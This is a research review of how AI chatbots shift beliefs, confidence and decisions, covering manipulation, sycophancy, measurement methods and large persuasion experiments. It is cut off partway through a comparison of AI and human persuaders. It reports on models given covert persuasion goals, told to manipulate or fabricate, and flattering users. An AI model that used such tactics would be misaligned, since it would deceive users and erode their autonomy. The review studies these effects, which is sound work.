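# How AI persuasion, explanation and personalisation affect human judgement

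## What does it mean for AI to influence human judgement?

Artificial intelligence influences human judgement when contact with an AI system changes what a person believes, favours or does, or how sure they are. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers studied such influence in advertising, election campaigns, medicine and friendship long before chatbots existed. Unlike a leaflet or a television advertisement, a chatbot can reply. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that this creates a new kind of risk, because a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange can shift a view in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what is said.

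YouGov surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries between mid-August and late September 2026 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Survey co-author Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, in the six countries with earlier data, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024, and 20% had used it for advice. Across all nine countries, 76% of the people who used it for advice trusted the answers. But 64% named a faster and easier answer as a reason for using AI, and only 21% named more reliable information, so trust does not seem to be what draws them in.

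ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI figures reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Many of their messages ask for help with some kind of judgement. In September 2026, practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, made up 28.1% of messages on the consumer plans, and requests for information another 20.2% (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). Politics is a small part of this. Pew Research Center found that a fifth of US adults use chatbots for medical advice (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), while only 8% were consulting them about the 2026 elections (*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Yet earlier experiments on AI persuasion dealt mainly with public policy, and with people in the US and UK, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues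 (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

### Belief, attitude, confidence and decision

A homeowner whose gas boiler is near the end of its life asks a chatbot whether to replace it with an electric heat pump. Her existing belief, a claim about the world that is true or false, is that a heat pump would cut her heating bill. Her attitude is how far she favours getting one, and she is lukewarm because a neighbour's pump is noisy. Her confidence is how sure she is that her belief is true, which she would put at 60%. Her decision is what she ends up doing, either signing the installer's contract or buying another boiler.

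A conversation can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose the chatbot sets out current energy prices and she learns that her bill would stay about the same. Her belief has changed, but she may still buy the heat pump because she wants to help the climate. Or suppose the chatbot simply repeats her own guess in an expert tone. This influences her too, even though her belief stays the same, because her confidence rises from 60% to 95% and she no longer bothers to get a second opinion.

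A study that asks only about attitudes can therefore miss important changes in behaviour, and a change in attitude does not show that behaviour has changed. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs before and after a conversation, then gave them two chances to act on their final view, one through a commitment in principle and one with money.

### Where a chatbot's position comes from

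The homeowner's chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. With only this training, the model can continue an essay for or against heat pumps, depending on how the essay begins.

Developers then put the model through post-training, further training that shapes how it behaves with users. In one common method, people compare alternative answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Post-training can make a model more helpful and more careful, and also more persuasive if developers reward persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe how learning from human preferences can unintentionally lead a model to project false confidence and give positive feedback. Both encourage sycophancy, the tendency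 to agree with, validate or flatter a user beyond what the evidence supports.

The last layer is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (whoever runs the service). The model receives these instructions before the user's first message, and the user usually never sees them. Changing only the system prompt can make the same model recommend heat pumps on a manufacturer's website and boilers on a gas supplier's.

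Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied a model's system prompt in experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal of moving the participant towards one side of a question about policy, finance or health. In one condition, they also instructed the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they kept the covert goal but instructed the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A finding about how AI affects people is therefore always about a model together with its instructions, and it may not hold for the same model under a different operator.

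### Routes of influence

AI influences judgement most visibly when it argues for a position. The homeowner may ask the model for the best case for a heat pump, or the operator may have instructed it to argue for one without telling her. Most experiments on AI persuasion study this situation, in which the model argues for a position that the researchers know.

Explanation works differently because the chatbot gives its reasons along with its conclusion. It might tell her that a heat pump suits her house because the walls are well insulated. The explanation lets her catch the mistake if she knows the walls have no insulation, but otherwise it may only make a wrong answer seem better supported.

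A prediction or advice can influence her without any argument. After the chatbot estimates next winter's bill, she tends to keep that number in mind when she compares quotes. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means relying heavily on the first piece of information, and El-Sayed and colleagues include it among the ways AI output can steer a choice.

AI can also influence judgement by selecting and adapting content. The chatbot may open with costs because it stored her remark last month about a tight budget. Such personalisation can simply make an answer relevant. El-Sayed and colleagues also describe how it can narrow what a person sees. For example, an assistant that has learned that a user doubts human-caused climate change might show him less that contradicts his view, and so strengthen it. Some selection happens in search engines, before anyone opens a chatbot. In the Reuters Institute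 survey, 57% of people had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in search engines in the past week.

The remaining way AI can influence judgement is by agreeing with people. If the homeowner hints that she has more or less decided, a sycophantic chatbot will tell her that her reasoning is sound. This influence is easy to overlook because it supports the view a person already leaned towards, but it can strengthen a mistaken belief and end a search for evidence that would have corrected it.

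One reply can combine advice, explanation, personalisation and agreement. For example, it might recommend something that fits her budget, give a reason and praise her good sense. She would have trouble saying which of these influenced her.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions by giving reasons or information that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, for instance through deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes this distinction and says that people often conflate the two. El-Sayed and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but use "persuasion" as an umbrella term and call the reason-giving kind "rational persuasion".

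Their definitions apply to what an AI system produces. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviours, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is also likely to have such an effect, but it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Because both definitions include reinforcement, they cover outputs that agree with what the person already believes. Neither definition requires the AI to have intended the effect. This makes them easier to apply to language models, since many philosophical accounts of manipulation require an intention and it is unclear whether a language model has any. However, Akbulut and colleagues' later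 version does refer to deliberately circumventing a person's capacity to reason.

On this view, manipulation always causes a process harm, meaning that it injures the person's autonomy, even if it fails or leaves her better off. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause an outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI that uses good arguments to talk someone into a healthier diet, after which the person develops an eating disorder. Researchers need to measure the two harms separately, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

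In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation mix. In another example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the distinction between them as contentious among researchers.

True but one-sided facts are even harder to classify. Suppose a heat pump manufacturer runs the homeowner's chatbot. The chatbot correctly tells her about a government grant, lower emissions and a long service life, but leaves out that running costs would go up in a draughty house like hers. By one measure this is persuasion, because she can inspect each reason she gets, but she cannot weigh the higher running costs if she doesn't know about them. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among their mechanisms of AI persuasion, in a group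 they rate as an intermediate risk, below outright deception.

Philosophers disagree on the answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Some hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which a person is unaware of and could not easily notice. On this view, whether the chatbot manipulates the homeowner depends on how easily she could notice the gap. Others hold that to manipulate is to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of the standards proper to them. Attention falls short when it is focused on what is less relevant to the choice, so on this view the chatbot manipulates her even though it never states a falsehood. Still others see manipulation as pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, which this chatbot does not apply.

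The most useful question for AI may be what role the chatbot appears to play. Someone who knows they are talking to a salesman has a reason to look for the other side. If a chatbot presents the same one-sided selection of facts as neutral advice, it exploits trust it has not earned, and the word "manipulation" fits. According to the encyclopedia, exaggeration also probably works best on people who expect objective advice. One-sidedness alone does not establish that influence is manipulative, since in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues even the control group, which read information cards and used no AI, saw a selection that favoured one option.

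### Three tests of a good influence

Changing a person's mind is neither good nor bad in itself. Simon notes that the same ability might be used to draw people away from harmful conspiracy theories or help them stop smoking, but also to talk someone into a cult or out of their savings. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) welcomes the finding that chatbots persuade mainly through facts and arguments, because it means that people respond to evidence. He considers the pessimistic view that rival camps will compete to supply convenient facts and invent them where none exist, but he expects people to lose trust in models that prove unreliable. A person who never changed her mind would be safe from invented facts, but she would be no better at judging, because she would also ignore every correction.

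Evaluating an influence therefore requires more than measuring how far it shifts someone's judgement. One test is whether the person ends up with truer beliefs and with confidence that matches the evidence. Another is whether she makes better decisions by her own aims, rather than those of the operator, the developer or a well-meaning expert. The third is whether she can still reason and dissent, by questioning the answer, finding out what is missing and reaching a different conclusion next time. The homeowner passes all three if she learns what a heat pump would cost her, chooses what suits her budget and her concern for the climate, and could explain why she might have chosen otherwise.

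The three tests require different evidence. The first requires questions with known answers, the second requires some knowledge of what the person wants, and the third usually takes a good deal of time.

They can also conflict. Giving someone sound reasons respects her reasoning, but can still lead her to a bad decision if a crucial fact is missing. For example, good evidence about nutrition might persuade her to give a child a meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, challenges the common assumption that rational persuasion is morally harmless, and argues that online settings are especially prone to wrongful forms of it.

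The opposite conflict arises when a doubtful method leads to a good decision. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, so a surgeon who chooses the first leaves the patient's beliefs accurate and may well steer him to the choice that serves him best, but she does so by using a quirk of his thinking. Defenders of such nudges reply that she has to phrase the figure somehow. The encyclopedia counters that a passenger in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into others, but this does not entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

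With AI, the conflict can also build up over months. If a chatbot keeps giving the homeowner correct answers about her boiler, mortgage and medication, her beliefs become more accurate and her decisions may improve each time, but she gets less and less practice at noticing wrong answers.

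## How is influence on beliefs and decisions measured?

Most studies of AI persuasion use the same basic design. Participants read a statement, such as "The government should pay half the cost of a heat pump", and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to chat with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and the others, the control group, to chat with a model about an unrelated subject such as travel. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

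Suppose average agreement goes from 50 to 62 in the persuaded group and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two final averages, which is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group rose 2 points without any persuasion. Such a rise can happen, for example, because people think harder about a question the second time they see it. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. If people chose whether to discuss heat pumps, those who did might already have been growing more supportive of them.

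Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the researchers calculated the effect as in the example. The calculation needs only the final ratings, but the first rating makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers see whose ratings changed. An average effect of 10 points may mean that everyone's rating changed by 10, or that half the group's ratings changed by 20 and the rest didn't change.

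### Comparing one effect with another

Because studies use different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If it is 25 points on the heat pump scale, an effect of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured support for petitions on a seven-point scale and found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations in its second experiment. On the heat pump scale, the same effect would be just under 4 points.

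The conversion can give a larger figure even when people's views have moved no further. In a group with more similar views, where the standard deviation is only 20, the same 10-point shift becomes 0.5. The conversion also doesn't make different outcomes equivalent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists attitude change, intentions, compliance and people's ratings of how effective a message seemed among the outcomes that studies count as persuasion.

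The measured effect also depends on when people give the second rating. They usually give it straight after the conversation, when the arguments are fresh. If the persuaded group averages 56 a month later and the control group still averages 52, then 4 of the original 10 points remain. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month.

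The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. A chatbot might seem to have a large effect compared with a chat about travel, but an unremarkable one compared with an hour of using a search engine. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that studies of how chatbots affect society should compare them with what people would otherwise have done. A comparison with a travel chat tests only whether the conversation about the issue had any effect at all.

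### Did the person end up closer to the truth?

A chatbot can shift people's beliefs by 10 points whether it argues for something true or something false, so the size of the shift doesn't show whether people became more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers ask people for probabilities on questions with known answers.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability someone states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The homeowner in the earlier example was 60% sure that a heat pump would cut her heating bill. Suppose a chatbot raises her confidence to 80%. If the claim is true, her score falls from (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it is false, her score rises from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.8² = 0.64.

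Her score improves by 0.12 if the claim is true and worsens by 0.28 if it is false. Over many such conversations, moving from 60% to 80% improves her average score only if more than 70% of the claims are true. A chatbot that makes people surer than the evidence warrants can therefore worsen their Brier scores, even if most of its claims are true.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment on how well people can check a model's answers. After participants talked to the model, the probability they gave to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75. The probability they gave to the model's own guess rose more, from 0.53 to 0.81. They followed wrong guesses less readily than right ones, but much of the benefit depended on the model being right.

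Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) separated persuasion from accuracy in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by controlling which answers the AI defended. Participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant that argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. When participants got no feedback on their answers, the assistant that had always been right then persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, so the persuasion rate did not show whether an assistant deserved trust.

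Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer. Whether the government should subsidise heat pumps, for example, depends partly on values, so a Brier score can't measure how accurate people's answers are.

### Measuring reliance

When an AI gives an answer instead of an argument, researchers can count how often people accept it. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Ann accepts 90% of both its right and its wrong answers. Ben accepts 90% of the right answers but only 50% of the wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one.

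| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected (of 20) | 2 | 10 |
| Final score | 74 | 82 |
| Total AI answers accepted | 90 | 82 |

Ann agrees with the AI more often than Ben does, but she scores below the 80 she would have got by copying it every time, while Ben scores above 80. Their underreliance is the same, since each rejects 8 of the AI's right answers, but Ann accepts 18 of its wrong answers and Ben accepts only 10.

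To beat this AI, a user has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Because there are four times as many right answers, she must reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right ones. Ben's rate is five times as high, since he rejects 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. As an AI improves, it becomes harder for people to add anything by checking it. With an AI that is right on 95 questions, the rate would have to be more than 19 times as high, and Ben's habits would give him a score of 88, well below the AI's.

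A questionnaire about trust does not measure how people rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Their literature search returned 729 results, but only 22 studies met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people relied on AI at the right times. The participants were novices in 20 of those 22 studies.

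Most of these studies measure what AI advice changes by asking people to answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to separate four cases. People who start out right and get wrong advice can keep their answer or abandon it, and people who start out wrong and get right advice can switch or refuse. These cases leave out people who were already wrong and got AI advice that matched their answer. They don't switch, so a study that counts only switches would miss the harm done by agreement.

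Other researchers skip these distinctions and ask whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. If Ann would have scored 65 without help, her 74 counts as a success by this test. But whether her score is actually a success depends on if she could have let the AI decide instead.

### Deliberation as a standard of good influence

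For political questions without an answer key, DeliberationBench compares a chatbot's influence with that of careful discussion among citizens. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* argues for this test and against rewarding models for leaving people's views alone, since that reward could lead a model to stop people changing their minds even when they want to.

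*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups and let them question competing experts, then ask for their views again. The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls in the US and had 4,088 Americans either discuss the same topics with one of six leading models or chat about travel. The instructions encouraged participants to use the chatbot as a discussion partner, and the chatbot's system prompt contained only an instruction to keep its name and maker secret. The experiment therefore tested how models influence people when the models have not been instructed to persuade.

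Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chats. The link was statistically significant for both general political issues and questions about how chatbots should behave, and did not appear in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, even though users found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

But the chats left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican practically unchanged, whereas in the original polls it shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot might flatter views that a fellow citizen would challenge, but they did not test this.

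They acknowledge several objections to their standard. No choice of briefing materials is entirely neutral. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, so they left out immigration. A model could also give someone better information than the poll did, yet score lower because it moved her views in the opposite direction from the poll.

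A more basic problem is that the benchmark compares only results, even though its authority comes from the fairness of the deliberation process. A chatbot that frightened people into the views that deliberators reached by discussion would score well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that matching results do not imply matching mechanisms, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. It is more useful as a warning sign. If a model moves people in the opposite direction from deliberation, that is a reason to investigate, especially if the shift suits the model's developer.

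### Following belief change within a conversation

PersuasionTrace, a platform built by Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asks people to rate a statement from 0 to 100 after every message from a chatbot. This can show when a person changed her mind, which two ratings cannot. The chatbot argues for the statement if the person starts at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. This rule makes a control group essential, because someone who happens to give an unusually low first rating will probably give a higher one next time even if the chatbot has no effect, and the change would be counted as movement towards the chatbot's side.

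Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people by the pattern of their ratings. In one group, 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the chatbot's position. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back, ending about 44 points closer. The average for all 84, about 23 points, describes hardly any of them. However, the sorting method will find groups in almost any data, and Moore and colleagues say they need larger samples to tell finer patterns apart. Asking for a rating after every message may also change the result, because people may try to look consistent.

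Even a rating after every message does not explain why someone resisted, because ratings can stay flat whether the argument was weak or the person distrusted the speaker. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) recommend reading the transcripts as well in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. In conversations from an experiment where a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, they found people who dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible.

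### Can a model stand in for the person?

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so some researchers have one model try to persuade another that plays a person. Moore and colleagues tested these simulated people with a chatbot that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". When ordinary language models played the person, their agreement changed more in response to this repetition than to real arguments from GPT-5. In one case, repetition raised a simulated person's agreement from 3% to 92%, while the arguments had almost no effect.

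Their alternative stores the simulated person's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a map of related beliefs with rules for how a change in one affects the others. A language model breaks each message into separate claims, the network updates the beliefs, and the language model writes a reply. Repetition changed this version's beliefs less than arguments did. Another AI rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones, but it was only very slightly better at predicting people's actual ratings, and that comparison covered a single statement.

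Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched 391 people in the UK one to one with simulated versions of themselves. Each person rated three topics before and after reading comments from Reddit. When given people's real starting views, five of the six main models showed no overall lean in either direction, but this average cancels out errors in opposite directions. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, yet its typical error was 0.8 of a step on a five-step scale. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real people did, but by smaller amounts. Without the real starting views, the models failed altogether, and adding details of age, background and personality did not reliably help.

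Simulated persuadees can help researchers find faults in an experiment or choose which ideas to try on people. They cannot yet replace people for estimating the size of an effect, or even for ranking persuaders. In tests by Moore and colleagues, the chatbot that only repeated itself ranked first or second out of six at persuading ordinary simulated people, but last at persuading the Bayesian version.

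### Threats to validity

One problem with experiments on real people is that researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot about a subject they might otherwise ignore. The results therefore measure the effect of a conversation, but not how many people would choose to have one. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. This suggests real interest, but only among people who had already signed up for a study.

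Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A control group does not fully solve this, because control participants who chat about travel have no argument to pretend to accept. However, in *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019), telling some of the more than 12,000 participants what the study was meant to show did not alter the results. Even paying people to give the expected answers had no consistent effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the wider evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026) and conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

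There is less evidence about asking the same question twice. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the main reassuring evidence comes from six experiments with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

Drop-out can undo the benefits of random assignment. If the group whose average rose to 62 has 100 members, and ten who would have stayed at 40 get annoyed and leave, the average of the remaining 90 is 64.4 and the apparent effect grows from 10 points to 12.4. Hackenburg and colleagues lost only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants after assignment, but found some signs that losses differed between conditions. They repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original view, and the main results held. In the example, the same assumption brings the average back to 62.

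The most serious doubt is whether attitudes predict action. In the petition experiments, with 14,779 people in the UK, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match) was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

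AI can also change what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a model competed against professional canvassers to raise money for charity, and the share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the model. But attitudes and actions do not necessarily change in the same people. In the petition experiments, attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did.

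## How persuasive are AI systems in conversation, and why?

In the largest experiments, about ten minutes of conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade moves people by roughly 10 points on a 0-100 scale. The effect depends a good deal on the subject. People are harder to persuade about candidates in a national election, because they have usually heard plenty about them already. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one of them, chosen at random, and then rated their preference again. According to Science in Poland, the model knew each person's initial preference and had instructions to stay positive,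 respectful and factual. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In the US experiment, with 2,306 people, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this is not a huge effect but is well above what he would expect from campaign ads. The experiments in Canada and Poland had no control group and compared people who had talked to one candidate's AI with people who had talked to the rival's. The two groups ended about 10 points apart, a gap that combines the effects of both AIs. The same comparison in the US gives 2.9 points, so the effect really was smaller there.

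Familiarity may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues found their largest effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, a subject most people had probably thought about less than they had about Trump. Among participants without strong views, those the AI urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable to the measure than those it urged to vote no. Even strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable than strong opponents in a control group.

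The effects shrank with time. Lin and colleagues surveyed the US participants again more than a month later and estimated that 0.8 points of the original shift in candidate preference remained. People who had talked to the pro-Harris model were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, but the two groups did not differ in their support for Trump.

These experiments also gave early evidence that the AI persuades partly by using facts and evidence. When the researchers told the model to avoid them, the gap between the rival groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case the drop overstates how much the facts contribute.

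### What makes one model more persuasive than another?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 19 models to test possible causes of AI persuasiveness separately. The experiments counted 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357.

One factor is scale, the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. To isolate its effect, the researchers gave open models of many sizes the same post-training for ordinary conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own undisclosed ways, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 had an effect of 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger, had effects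 of 10.5 and 9.1 points.

Two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Going by the trend across all the models, a company would need to use more than a hundred times as much computation to get the same gain.

Post-training can also aim at persuasion directly, and the researchers tried two ways. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. The second method, selecting among draft replies, did work. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and brought a model with only 8 billion parameters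 (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone with modest equipment could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot without the restrictions that companies put on their own. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to help much.

Instructions mattered about as much as this selection did. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Seven described a strategy, and one said only to be as persuasive as possible. The simple instruction produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to supply many facts and pieces of evidence raised this to 10.6, the best result of the eight. Two methods well regarded in political psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing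 out the listener's views at length. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such methods may work better when people use them than when an AI does, because listeners may find an AI less empathetic.

Targeting added very little to the model's persuasiveness. In some conditions the model received the person's initial rating and their explanation of it, and in others also their age, gender, education, party and more. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Lin and colleagues likewise found that withholding personal information from the model did not significantly reduce its persuasiveness in Poland, although studies with other designs have reached conflicting results.

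To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of features it predicted would be most persuasive. The observed effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

### Conversation and information density

To measure how much a two-way conversation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a static 200-word message by the same model instead. Conversation added 2.9 points to the 6.1-point effect of GPT-4o's message, and 3.6 points to the 6.9-point effect of GPT-4.5's. Earlier, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were larger and could detect a smaller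 difference, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the exchange itself, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and probably exposed people to much more argument than a 200-word message.

AI systems tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations as a measure of information density. "A heat pump lasts about 20 years" would count, but "heat pumps are good for the country" would not. The instructions that led models to make more claims also led to larger persuasive effects, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim went with an extra 0.3 points. The correlation rests on only eight instructions in each set of conversations, so its true value could be far lower. But selecting replies for persuasiveness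 also made the open models state more facts, although nobody had told the selecting model to look for facts. Across all the conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasive effect.

### The loss of accuracy

An automated check, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell in many of the conditions where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was more persuasive than the older GPT-4o, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. In the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive techniques, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

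The evidence suggests that the models do not persuade people by making things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect did not increase. After they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The likelier explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. The imitation training also supports this, since it made models more accurate but no more persuasive.

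In the US election experiment, the pro-Trump model made less accurate statements than the pro-Harris model, even though both were told to stick to facts. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai take this as a sign that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what a model knows.

### AI against human persuaders

For some time, the best evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled the studies that compared them directly and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, too small to distinguish from zero. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be half a point.

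The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, produced a very different result. In the first three, 4,055 people rated their agreement with one or more of ten British policy proposals, then discussed them by text message with either a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human. The AI was one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and was instructed to supply facts, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

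The researchers sought out skilled persuaders to give the humans a fair chance against the AI. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed over 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

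| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 bonus per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes; proposals a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
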